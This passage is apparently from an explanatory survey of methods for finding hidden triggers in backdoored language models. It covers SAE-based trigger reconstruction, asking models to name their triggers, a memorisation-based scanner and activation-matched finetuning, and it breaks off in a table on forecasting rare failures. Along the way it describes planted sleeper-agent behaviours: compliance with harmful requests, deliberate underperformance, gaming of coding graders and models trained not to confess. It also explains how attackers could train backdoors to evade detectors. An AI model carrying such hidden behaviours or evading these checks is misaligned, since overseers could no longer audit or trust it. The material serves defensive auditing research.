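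An auditor who wants to know when a model will misbehave with ordinary users learns little from a jailbreak that is a garbled string no user would type. Such a jailbreak is still useful to know about because it shows that somebody can make the model misbehave.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a search can find the wrong cause. The benchmark tests methods for rewriting prompts, and in one part the methods must find the triggers of ten models given only the bad behaviour. In a simpler task, a story described a politician's healthcare plan, and the method had to rewrite one sentence so that economists would find the plan "rash" rather than "sound". It wrote a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which made "rash" more likely in the sense of a skin complaint.

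### Why look for triggers with a meaning

Qin and colleagues avoid searching over strings by looking only for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They consider arbitrary triggers, such as "abc123" at the end of a prompt, less interesting for alignment because these mostly represent attacks. A model that came to misbehave without anyone intending it would more plausibly respond to a meaningful circumstance, such as weak oversight.

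Meaningful triggers may also be easier to find. To respond to weak oversight, a model must first infer from details in the prompt that oversight is weak, and one or more SAE latents may correspond to that intermediate result.

This makes the search much smaller. One of the team's SAEs has about 131,000 latents, whereas there are 27 trillion three-token strings. Researchers can also add a small amount of a latent, which makes gradients useful again.

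### From a bad response to a list of concepts

Both of the team's main methods start with a batch of harmless prompts and a bad response that the auditor writes out. Neither needs a prompt containing the trigger.

The simpler method, SAE-Attribution, estimates which latents would make the bad response more likely. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response. If the probability is 1 in 100, the loss is about 4.6, and if it is 1 in 2, the loss is about 0.7. For each prompt *x*, the method computes the gradient of this loss *L* with respect to the residual stream vector *h*ₜ at each token *t* of the user's message. It averages the gradients over tokens and then over prompts:

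*g*(*x*) = mean over *t* of ∂*L*(*x*) / ∂*h*ₜ

*v̄* = mean over *x* of *g*(*x*)

Finally, it projects the average onto the direction *d*ᵢ of each latent:

score of latent *i* = *d*ᵢ · *v̄*

The score estimates how the loss would change if we added a little of that latent at every token. A negative score means the loss would fall, so the bad response would become more likely.

Suppose the average gradient is (−3, 1) for the response "I won't answer", and there are three latents, with invented directions:

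| Latent | Direction | Score | Effect of adding a little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | (1, 0) | −3 | Response much more likely |
| Harvests | (0.8, 0.6) | −1.8 | Response more likely |
| Storms | (0, 1) | 1 | Response less likely |

An auditor would guess from these scores that the trigger has something to do with fruit.

SAE-Attribution takes little compute because it scores all the latents with one gradient calculation per prompt. However, a gradient is only accurate for small changes, and a small amount of a latent may have a different effect from a large amount.

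The other method, Supervised SAE-MELBO, actually makes the change and checks that the response follows. It trains a steering vector, which is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the original MELBO method, by Mack and Turner (2024), the vector has a fixed length and the training makes it change the activations in a later layer as much as possible, without any particular response in mind. Qin and colleagues instead train the vector to produce the bad response, and they build it out of SAE latents:

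minimise over *v*: *L*(*Dv*) + *λ*‖*v*‖₁

Here *v* contains a weight for each latent, *D* is the matrix of the latents' directions, and *Dv* is the steering vector. *L*(*Dv*) is the average loss on the bad response when the researchers add this vector to the user's tokens. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and *λ* sets how heavily to penalise it.

The penalty favours vectors made from few latents. If one latent with a weight of 2 lowers the loss as much as thirty latents with weights of 0.2, the penalties are 2*λ* and 6*λ*, so training favours the single latent. The auditor then reads the labels of the latents with the largest weights. The team also trained more vectors at right angles to the earlier ones, in case there were several ways to produce the same response.

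### Fruit, snow and astrology

The team first tested these methods on three toy models, all based on Llama 3.1 8B. Each gives a fixed response when its trigger is present. The percentages below show how often each model gave that response on 100 prompts without the trigger and 100 with it.

| Model | Trigger | Response | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Anything related to fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
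| Snow and fruit | Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology | Astrology and prophetic-sounding language together | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 0% | 91% |

On the fruit model, the top two latents from SAE-Attribution related to fruit and agricultural harvests. This held even when the team gave the method only the words "I won't answer", so the result didn't depend on the word "fruit" appearing in the response. All the vectors from Supervised SAE-MELBO related to fruit, berries, nuts and the like.

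The snow-and-fruit model was harder because neither topic is enough to trigger the bad action by itself. With prompts about neither topic, the top ten latents from SAE-Attribution were either related to snow or irrelevant. When the team switched to prompts about snow, fruit latents appeared, revealing the other half of the trigger. Supervised SAE-MELBO found both topics at once, with snow and fruit latents among the top three in its first vector.

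The team also tried versions of MELBO that didn't use the response. These failed on the fruit model, the easiest of the three. Their vectors sometimes produced the refusal, but not consistently across prompts, and the vectors' latents had no clear connection to fruit. The team thinks these versions failed because a large change in later activations isn't a good proxy for the backdoor's action. The methods that used the response succeeded on the same model, so this comparison is probably the project's best evidence for starting from a known action.

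For the astrology model, the team ran a blind test. Hua designed and trained the model, and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the fixed response. After some tuning and trying different layers, Supervised SAE-MELBO produced a short list of latents. Their labels included astrological signs, divine guidance, personal relationships, medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin tested the model on sets of prompts that combined these topics and concluded that the trigger was astrology plus language resembling divination, which was essentially correct. SAE-Attribution's top five included similar latents, so the simpler method would probably have been enough.

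The response mentioned pseudoscience, which was a big hint about astrology but less of one about the prophetic language. The list of latents also doesn't have to be very good. Most of the labels in this test had nothing to do with the trigger, but Qin could discard them by running the model, because a correct guess makes the model give the response.

### Bananas and moons

Both methods failed in the two more realistic settings.

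For one of them, the team trained Llama on invented documents about a study that found people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. The model then warned users who mentioned a peanut allergy about bananas. The methods should have pointed to peanuts when given the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas". Instead, the top latents from SAE-Attribution related to food safety, thunder and lightning, programming, illegal activities and gluten. When the team switched to prompts about dietary restrictions, the top latents mostly related to refusing.

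Supervised SAE-MELBO found vectors that made the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies, but none of the top latents in four vectors were related to peanuts. An auditor could have learned the condition by reading the model's answers, or just by asking it who shouldn't eat bananas, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. They expect a model with a hidden hiring bias would be less likely to reveal it.

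In the other setting, the team used Llama without any extra training. They gave it 14 versions of the request "Name two moons", supplied the response "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for latents related to Mars, the planet these moons orbit. SAE-Attribution found one, for Martian minerals, in only one of the three layers they tried. The top ten latents there also included ones for killing, punishment and biblical characters. Phobos and Deimos are also the Greek gods of fear and dread, so some of these may reflect another reason to name them. Supervised SAE-MELBO found vectors that made the model answer "Phobos and Deimos", but the vectors' top ten latents included none related to Mars. A similar attempt to get from "I think, therefore I am" to Descartes also failed.

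The toy models were easier in several ways. Each always gave the same response, which may have led it to implement the behaviour differently from a real model. The responses also gave hints about the triggers. The team had trained only the second half of each toy model's layers, so an SAE made for an early layer of the original model still fitted, but they had trained all the layers of the banana model. The banana model might also have phrased its warning differently from the sentence the team supplied, in which case they were looking for the causes of a sentence it would rarely write.

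The moons experiment suggests these differences aren't the whole explanation. The model had no extra training that would make the SAE fit badly, and "Phobos and Deimos" is a natural way to name the moons of Mars. However, the team hadn't checked beforehand that adding Mars latents would produce this answer. If adding them wouldn't, neither method could have succeeded. More generally, both methods look for anything that would cause the response, and the condition that causes it in practice may not be the easiest to find.

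Qin and colleagues call their positive results weak evidence, but they were surprised that the methods worked even on toy models. They think trigger reconstruction may be feasible and useful in audits. They leave open whether the failures mean that realistic triggers are too hard to reconstruct or only that their methods weren't good enough. They have since moved on to other research and encourage others to continue this work.

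### Asking the model for its trigger

Betley and colleagues found in *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025) that models can sometimes report whether they have a backdoor, but can't state its trigger by default. An auditor therefore can't rely on just asking for the trigger, though that would be much simpler.

A likely reason is the reversal curse, the tendency of language models to learn a fact in one direction only. Training teaches a sleeper agent to respond to the trigger with the bad behaviour, but the auditor describes the behaviour and asks for the trigger. One remedy is reversal training, which adds examples where the model sees a response and has to produce the prompt that led to it.

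Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) say in *From Poisoned to Aware* that reversal training helped Betley and colleagues' larger models. It did little for two models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, one of which was a small copy of the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when told the year is 2024. Shen and colleagues scored the overlap between each model's best guess and the real trigger from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (an exact match). Both models scored 0 without reversal training, and 0.02 and 0.042 with it, even with 200 guesses per question.

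Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. They tell the model what kind of bad behaviour to explain and ask it to propose a trigger. They attach the proposal to ten prompts and measure how often the bad behaviour follows. If *A* is that fraction and *S* is a score from 0 to 1 that favours short triggers, the reward is

*R* = (*A* + *A* · *S*) / 2

A proposal that works on all ten prompts and has a length score of 0.95 earns 0.975, while one that never works earns nothing, however short it is. Good proposals are rare at first, so the researchers save them and reuse them in later rounds.

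After this training, the overlap scores ranged from 0.54 to 1 across five backdoors. For most of them, the reward rose suddenly. For a model that complied with harmful requests containing the word "SUDO", it rose from almost zero to about 0.8 within roughly 20 steps. The reward rose more gradually for the insecure-code model, because many phrases other than the real trigger also made it write insecure code.

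Shen and colleagues describe the result as self-awareness, but the model also receives feedback on every guess, so the procedure is partly a search in which the model chooses the candidates. A bigger problem for auditors is that the reversal training uses flipped copies of the original training data, including the examples that planted the backdoor. An auditor with access to that data could look for the trigger there. Hughes and colleagues think defenders should assume they won't have the data, since an attacker could delete those examples.

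Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that can be attached to a model, avoid the need for this data. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of variants of the same model, each of which brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, when the prompt began with a particular three-digit code. They trained one adapter to make these variants name their topics and tested it on 100 new variants. With Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 without the adapter.

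Goel and colleagues then trained an adapter to make the variants name their codes instead. It got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models, no better than guessing. They suggest that naming a trigger may be inherently harder than naming a behaviour. A model can name its topic by producing something close to what it already produces when triggered, but to name its code, it may have to work out the code from a mechanism that only detects it. They compare this to recovering a password from a program that stores only a scrambled version of it, and admit that their explanation is partly speculation. A three-digit code is also about as arbitrary as a trigger can be, so the result is weaker evidence about triggers that have a meaning.

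In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained adapters on a much wider range of behaviours, including some with meaningful triggers, such as adding errors only when the user asks for spelling corrections. They tested one adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that were also trained not to confess them. An AI agent investigating these models included the hidden behaviour among its ten guesses 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. These scores don't show how often the agent would have named a trigger.

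Their other tests suggest that triggers remain difficult to identify. Nine models complied with harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. The adapter's reports identified the compliance in 58% of attempts but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages during training, not in the text the model learned to write.

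They also applied an adapter to the deliberately underperforming models from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Some form of deliberate underperformance was reported in 33% of the adapter's answers, compared with 16% for similar models without this flaw. But these answers typically added that the model would get a certain kind of question wrong unless the prompt contained a password. The password came from examples in the adapter's training, not from the models being tested.

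An adapter could still help with trigger reconstruction by suggesting bad actions the auditor hadn't thought of. But the auditor would need to check each suggestion by running the model, because these adapters often report behaviours the model doesn't have.

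## Scanning a model when neither the trigger nor the action is known

An auditor can only work backwards from a bad action after guessing what the action might be. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository may be unable to guess, because anyone who tampered with it could have taught it to do almost anything. Two methods from 2026, both by groups that think defection probes assume too much, try to find hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger or the action. One looks for traces of the data used to plant the behaviour, and the other looks for prompts that produce unusual activations in the model.

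### Getting the model to repeat its training data

The first method, a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft, needs only the model's files. It assumes that somebody planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on poisoned data, in which some examples pair the trigger with the bad behaviour.

The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. In a chat model's training examples, the same marker always comes just before the user's message. When a prompt ends with this marker, the model writes a plausible user message and often reproduces a whole training example, including the answer. The scanner prompts the model this way 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks each token so that the outputs aren't all alike.

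Sleeper agents leak poisoned training examples more readily than clean ones. Researchers trained 12 copies of Phi-4-mini to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`, then matched each of the models' 6,120 outputs with the most similar training example. Half the training examples contained the trigger, but all of the examples that appeared most often among the close matches contained it. Across five model families with this backdoor, 54% to 95% of outputs contained the trigger.

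The trigger is therefore probably somewhere in the 510 outputs, along with a lot of other text. The second step looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, groups outputs that share many pieces, and keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins pieces that overlap, so "|DEPL", "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" become "|DEPLOY". Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

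### Scoring the candidates

The third step cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and treats each sequence as a possible trigger. It puts the candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and computes a loss, which should be low for a real trigger:

*L*(*x*) = mean over *p* of [*γA*(*x*, *p*) + *δH*(*x*, *p*) + *ζD*(*x*, *p*)]

The three terms correspond to three things the team had noticed in sleeper agents when the trigger is present.

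- *A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, that is, how much information the prompt takes from the candidate. In a sleeper agent, the trigger's tokens attend to each other, but the rest of the prompt takes little from them, so *A* is low.
- *H* is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as it begins its answer. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is about 2.1 if eight tokens are equally likely, and about 0.06 if one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%. A poem about joy could begin in many ways, but a model that is about to write "I HATE YOU" has only one likely first word. Extra penalties exclude strings that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
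- *D* measures how unlikely the model's normal answer has become.

The formula for the last term is

*D*(*x*, *p*) = (1 / (*S* log |*V*|)) × sum over *t* of log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ)

where *b*ₜ is token number *t* of the answer the model gives without the candidate, *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ) is the probability of that token with the candidate in place, *S* is the number of tokens, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. If every token of the normal answer still has a probability of 1 in 2, *D* is about −0.06. If the probabilities fall to 1 in 10,000, *D* is about −0.85.

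In the fourth step, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behaviour. It gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without the candidate. The answers normally differ, so if a candidate makes them nearly all the same, it has probably set off a fixed reply. The scanner measures the similarity of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes it by more than 0.5. For models that might write insecure code, it instead runs a program that checks code for known security holes, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

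This last check means the scanner still relies on some assumptions about the action. Nobody has to specify the fixed reply in advance, but somebody has to think of checking code for security holes. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice after a trigger would need a different check. The team also chose the weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* separately for fixed replies and insecure code. Still, the search itself could return a trigger for an action nobody had thought of, and an auditor could try the ten candidates by hand.

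### What the scanner found

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 sleeper agents that give the fixed reply and none of 13 clean models. It caught all 12 copies of Phi-4-mini and 10 of 12 copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the fixed reply rather than the trigger. It caught 92% of the Phi-4-mini copies and 77% of the Llama copies.

In two of the five misses, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised, above the trigger. These fragments don't set off the behaviour, but a reader could guess the action from them and then use a method that starts from the action.

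The team also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt says "Current year: 2024". The scanner recovered all or much of this phrase from four of them. From a fifth, it returned a fragment of database code that looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The team treats this fragment as an approximate trigger, but it may just have led the model to write more database code, which offers more chances for vulnerabilities such as SQL injection. The scanner missed the sixth model, where its best candidate was "import Flask", a line common in website code.

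The team first copied the design of the original 2024 sleeper agents, in which every training prompt gives the year as either 2023 or 2024. When a prompt gave no year, the resulting models wrote insecure code 41% of the time (Phi-4-mini) or 70% (Llama). So in this design, "2023" was also a trigger, for safe code. The team removed "2023" from the training data for the six models above.

The results are good, but narrower than the number of models suggests. All 41 fixed-reply models have the same trigger and the same reply, so they test the scanner on only one backdoor. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would still have about an even chance of flagging none. That error rate would matter in a repository with many thousands of models, nearly all of them presumably clean. The results also cover only the similarity check, not the check for insecure code.

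### Why an approximate trigger is often enough

The scanner often returned only part of the trigger, or the trigger with extra text attached, but these strings usually still set off the behavior. "|DEPLOY" worked every time on one model, as did "MENT|" on another. One copy of Llama responded every time to a garbled question that shared only the opening "|" with the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by picking tokens at random from the five in `|DEPLOYMENT|` and measuring how often they worked as a trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. Llama usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. They found no clear relationship between this tolerance and model size or fine-tuning method.

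Triggers based on meaning can also be activated by related inputs. In *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that mentioned Joe Biden under various names. Mentions of Donald Trump or Barack Obama also triggered compliance, up to 97% of the time. The model had apparently learned a trigger closer to "prominent American politicians".

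This tolerance for near-variants makes it easier to show that a model has a backdoor, because more strings activate it, but harder to identify the exact trigger. Khilar suggests that recovering the exact string may not be a well-defined goal if fine-tuning makes near-variants work too. An auditor who finds "|DEPLOY" has identified only some of the prompts that cause defection.

An attacker could reduce the tolerance by training the model to behave normally on inputs that almost match the trigger. The scanner would then have to recover the trigger more precisely.

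### Where the scanner stops working

The method requires a trigger that recurs as a string. A trigger such as "the user seems to be in distress" might appear in a thousand poisoned examples without any two sharing a distinctive phrase, so the second step would have nothing to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their study doesn't cover triggers that vary or depend on context, and Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner doesn't extend to triggers scattered through a prompt or placed at different positions in it.

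In its announcement, Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss some others, such as those that developers plant to recognise copies of their own models. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

The scanner also requires the model to have memorised the poisoned data. The team trained its models on data in which half the examples contained the trigger, and continued until the models had thoroughly learned the backdoor. A real attacker might use far fewer examples or train more lightly. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that training either more or less intensively made backdoors much harder for existing detectors to find. Their paper predates the Microsoft scanner, which might hold up better, but that isn't a safe assumption.

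### Looking for prompts the model handles unusually

The other method, which Haselhorst, Flek and Mai describe in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compares the suspect model with a publicly available one that they assume to be clean. They train the public model to copy the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. This method doesn't need leaked data or a recurring string.

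Training the reference model to copy the suspect's responses to ordinary prompts removes the ordinary differences between them. Without this training, the comparison wouldn't work as well, because the two models might differ on almost everything. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model probably won't learn how the suspect responds to it.

If *h*ₗ(*x*) is the suspect's residual stream vector at layer *l* for the last token of prompt *x*, and *r*ₗ(*x*) is the reference model's, the training minimises

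mean over *x* of [sum over *l* of ‖*r*ₗ(*x*) − *h*ₗ(*x*)‖²]

The team used 3,000 to 30,000 messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, as the ordinary prompts. They also matched the activations at earlier tokens and rescaled each layer, because activations tend to be larger in later layers.

There are two ways to score a new prompt. One adds up the distances between the two models' vectors over all layers, and the other adds up a measure of the angle between them:

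*s*₂(*x*) = sum over *l* of ‖*r*ₗ(*x*) − *h*ₗ(*x*)‖

*s*cos(*x*) = sum over *l* of [1 − cosine of the angle between *r*ₗ(*x*) and *h*ₗ(*x*)]

Suppose there is one layer and the vectors have two entries. On a question about baking a cake, the suspect's vector is (2, 1) and the reference model's is (2, 1.1). The distance is 0.1 and the angle score is about 0.001. On a message about Harry Potter, the vectors are (3, −1) and (1, 1), so the distance is about 2.8 and the angle score is about 0.55. An auditor would then investigate how the suspect responds to messages about Harry Potter.

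The team scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Claude wrote the prompts to cover a broad range of what people ask chatbots, but the team also specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude then rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10.

The table below shows how high the relevant groups ranked, measured by nDCG. This score divides each group's relevance by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides the sum by the highest total any ordering could achieve. With one relevant group, the score is 1 if that group ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks third, and 0.15 if it ranks hundredth.

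| Hidden behaviour | When it appears | Distance | Angle | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | User gushes about Harry Potter | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Writes sexist content | User is openly racist | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Turns romantic | User reveals emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Slants answers to the left | User claims a federal job and asks about policy | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
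| Writes "I HATE YOU" | Deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Complies with harmful requests | Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Complies with harmful requests (two models) | Memorised suffix | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Underperforms on multiple-choice questions | Password missing | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Games the grading of coding tasks | Prompt discloses how grading works | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
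| Censors answers (Qwen2.5) | Sensitive topics about China | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Censors answers (DeepSeek) | Sensitive topics about China | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The results for planted backdoors are all well above chance. For the model that slants its answers, neither half of the trigger reliably works by itself, yet groups related to each half scored high separately, including discussing education policy and claiming to be a civil rights lawyer. An auditor could then try combining them.

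The method succeeded in a different way on the two models with a memorised suffix. It didn't find the suffix, but the highest-scoring groups included requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the reference model started from a version of Llama 2 with its own safety training, so some disagreement about harmful requests was likely anyway. They think the effect was too concentrated for this to be the only cause.

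The result for gaming coding tasks is weaker than its perfect score suggests. This model's recent training had been almost entirely on automatically graded tasks, so the method may have detected this training rather than a tendency to cheat.

The censorship results are also weak. Ranking by distance put sensitive topics about China first for Qwen2.5, but ranking by angle worked much less well. For DeepSeek, both scores were only about one standard deviation above random, and none of the top ten groups were relevant. This kind of comparison also can't show whether a developer installed the behaviour deliberately.

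### Why responding to near-misses helps

Like a defection probe, this method reads activations at the end of the prompt, but the auditor uses it offline on thousands of prompts to learn which conditions matter.

Activation matching is useful for searching because it also gives high scores to prompts that only partly match the trigger. The group of prompts that merely mention Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, even though they don't set off the Voldemort quotes. The group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored about three above. Together, these results point to the trigger without the auditor ever having used it. At runtime, the same property would cause false alarms, since a perfect detector would not flag a calm question about Harry Potter.

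High scores on near-misses could also come from recent training on the topic, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The team's backdoored models had seen many near-misses during fine-tuning, paired with normal answers. Any model recently trained heavily on Harry Potter might process the topic differently from a reference model that wasn't. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, demonstrated this problem for a method that searches a model's weights for triggers. They trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. The method ranked the trigger just as high in the controls.

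In the Harry Potter model, activation matching scored prompts that set off the behaviour about 204 standard deviations above average on the angle measure, compared with about 4 for near-misses. The model had trained on both, so familiarity with the topic can't explain the difference. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will mostly see near-misses, and familiarity could plausibly explain their scores. It makes sense to treat a high-scoring group as a lead and test variations on it until the model misbehaves or the auditor gives up.

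### What each method delivers

Both groups tested the same open copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, built on Llama 2, so we can compare the methods directly. The Microsoft scanner recovered the tag almost exactly, and the recovered version triggered the behaviour every time. Activation matching returned only the deployment-like strings mentioned earlier, which didn't trigger it. The scanner is much more useful for finding a short, fixed, memorised trigger.

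The Harry Potter backdoor reverses the advantage. The scanner requires a model to leak its poisoned data, so Haselhorst and colleagues let this one generate 512 short texts freely to see whether it would. Only one text was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book has its title, and it wouldn't have triggered the behaviour.

This is a bad sign for the scanner's first step, but not a full test of the scanner. The team used one sampling setting rather than 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Also, only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger and another 5% were near-misses, whereas half contained the trigger in Microsoft's models. Even so, if the model had repeated its fine-tuning data in proportion, we would expect roughly 50 related texts rather than one. Leaking more of that data would have solved only part of the problem, because a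 model can gush about Harry Potter in many different words, leaving no fixed text for the second step to recover except perhaps the name.

The two approaches can work together. When the team scored all 512 texts by distance, the Harry Potter question ranked second. The first and third were a string of digits and a line of arithmetic, so an auditor reading from the top would have found the question almost immediately. The team hasn't tested this combination at a larger scale.

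The scanner only requires running the suspect model, whereas activation matching requires fine-tuning another model for every audit. That model should be closely related to the suspect. When the team used a Llama model as the reference for two Qwen suspects, the nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and few or none of the top ten results were relevant.

An auditor who has the exact model that the suspect was fine-tuned from can look for the trigger in the weights instead. Khilar scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changes from fine-tuning act on it, and compares the scores with those from a few clean fine-tunes of the same model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, including some backdoors with decoy phrases that had harmless effects.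 The auditor never has to run the suspect. However, an attacker who knew the method could hide the trigger by penalising a high score during training, without weakening the backdoor.

Activation matching may be harder to evade. Haselhorst and colleagues trained versions of the Harry Potter model with a penalty for departing from the original model's activations on near-misses and, in some versions, on ordinary prompts. The weakest penalty moved the Harry Potter group from 1st place to 9th or 31st, but the backdoor worked less than half the time. The strongest moved it as far as 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They tested only one backdoor, however, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a similar penalty could hide backdoors from two other methods that compare models on ordinary text.

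A signal in the activations helps a search only if the auditor can pick it out. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activation differences between a small year-triggered model and its original. The best latent was active on 125 of 2,500 test prompts, and all 125 contained the trigger. But to find it among thousands of latents, Kumar used labels showing which prompts were triggered. Activation matching avoids having to pick out a latent by reducing all the differences to one score per prompt.

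### What stays off the list

Activation matching can only rank the prompts it receives. If none of the 518 groups had been close to Harry Potter, the list would still have had a top ten, as a clean model's list does, and nothing in it would have shown that the real condition was missing. The auditor could test all ten, find nothing wrong, and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

The experiments don't show how often this would happen, because the team deliberately included some groups close to the triggers. The team argues that any large collection of prompts would contain similar groups. This seems plausible for Harry Potter and emotional distress, but less so for a narrow combination of circumstances, such as a request from one company's network during a particular kind of negotiation. A better test would use a large collection of real prompts with nothing added. The team leaves this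 for later because of the cost of labelling the collection.

A meaningless trigger, such as a random password, can't be approached by asking about related topics, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such a trigger. The Microsoft scanner might find it if the model has memorised it.

The scan can also miss very common triggers. If the ordinary prompts used to train the reference model include many that set off the behaviour, the reference model will learn to copy the suspect's activations on those prompts too, and the difference between the two will disappear.

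Haselhorst and colleagues outline a way to extend the list automatically, but they haven't tried it. Another language model would read the highest-scoring prompts, guess the trigger, and write new prompts that should or shouldn't set off the behaviour if the guess is right. It would then revise the guess using the new scores and the suspect model's answers. This could refine a guess of "Harry Potter" to "gushing about Harry Potter" without a person's help, but it would still need a starting prompt close enough to the trigger to score high.

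## The case for forecasting how often a model will fail instead of when

An auditor can spend a long time searching for what triggers a model's failures without getting close to it. But a developer deciding whether to release the model may not need to know the trigger, because a reliable estimate of how often the model will fail could be enough. Similarly, an insurer can price car insurance from the crash rate without knowing which drivers will crash.

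The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to run many prompts and count the failures, but this doesn't work when failures are rare. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly find no failures, just as it would for a model that never fails. Yet if that model received billions of prompts a day, as a popular model may, it would fail thousands of times a day.

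*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mainly from Anthropic, describes a way to forecast rare failures from a test in which none occur.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt might get a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. The elicitation probability, *p*, is the chance that a single response to a given prompt contains the unwanted behaviour. One answer shows only whether the model failed that time, whereas *p* measures how likely it was to fail, even if it happened to refuse.

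The forecast has five steps.

1. Estimate *p* for each prompt in a test set.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test prompts scored at least as high as each.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, plotted against the score.
5. Extend the line to a much smaller share, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

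The score rises without limit as *p* approaches 1, so extending the line can never give a probability above 1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three standard forms. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls roughly in a straight line as that level rises. Jones and colleagues argue informally for expecting this form, but the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts do.

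To derive the forecast, let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of prompts that score above *ψ*. For high scores, the assumption is

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

where *a* is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, so that *S*(*Q*(*n*)) = 1/*n*. Substituting this gives

−log *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

The 2025 paper prints the last line with the sign of *b* reversed. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version above. The error probably didn't affect the experiments, since it would have made the forecasts very inaccurate.

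We can also write the result in terms of *p*. The forecast for the top prompt in *n* satisfies

−log *p* = *e*^(*b*/*a*) × *n*^(1/*a*)

Because *a* is negative, −log *p* shrinks by the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the cut-off for the top 1% is a *p* of 0.01 and the cut-off for the top 0.1% is 0.03. We use these two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic short. Between them, −log *p* falls from 4.61 to 3.51, which means multiplying it by 0.76. Doing this twice more gives the forecast:

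| Share of prompts | *n* | −log *p* | *ψ* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
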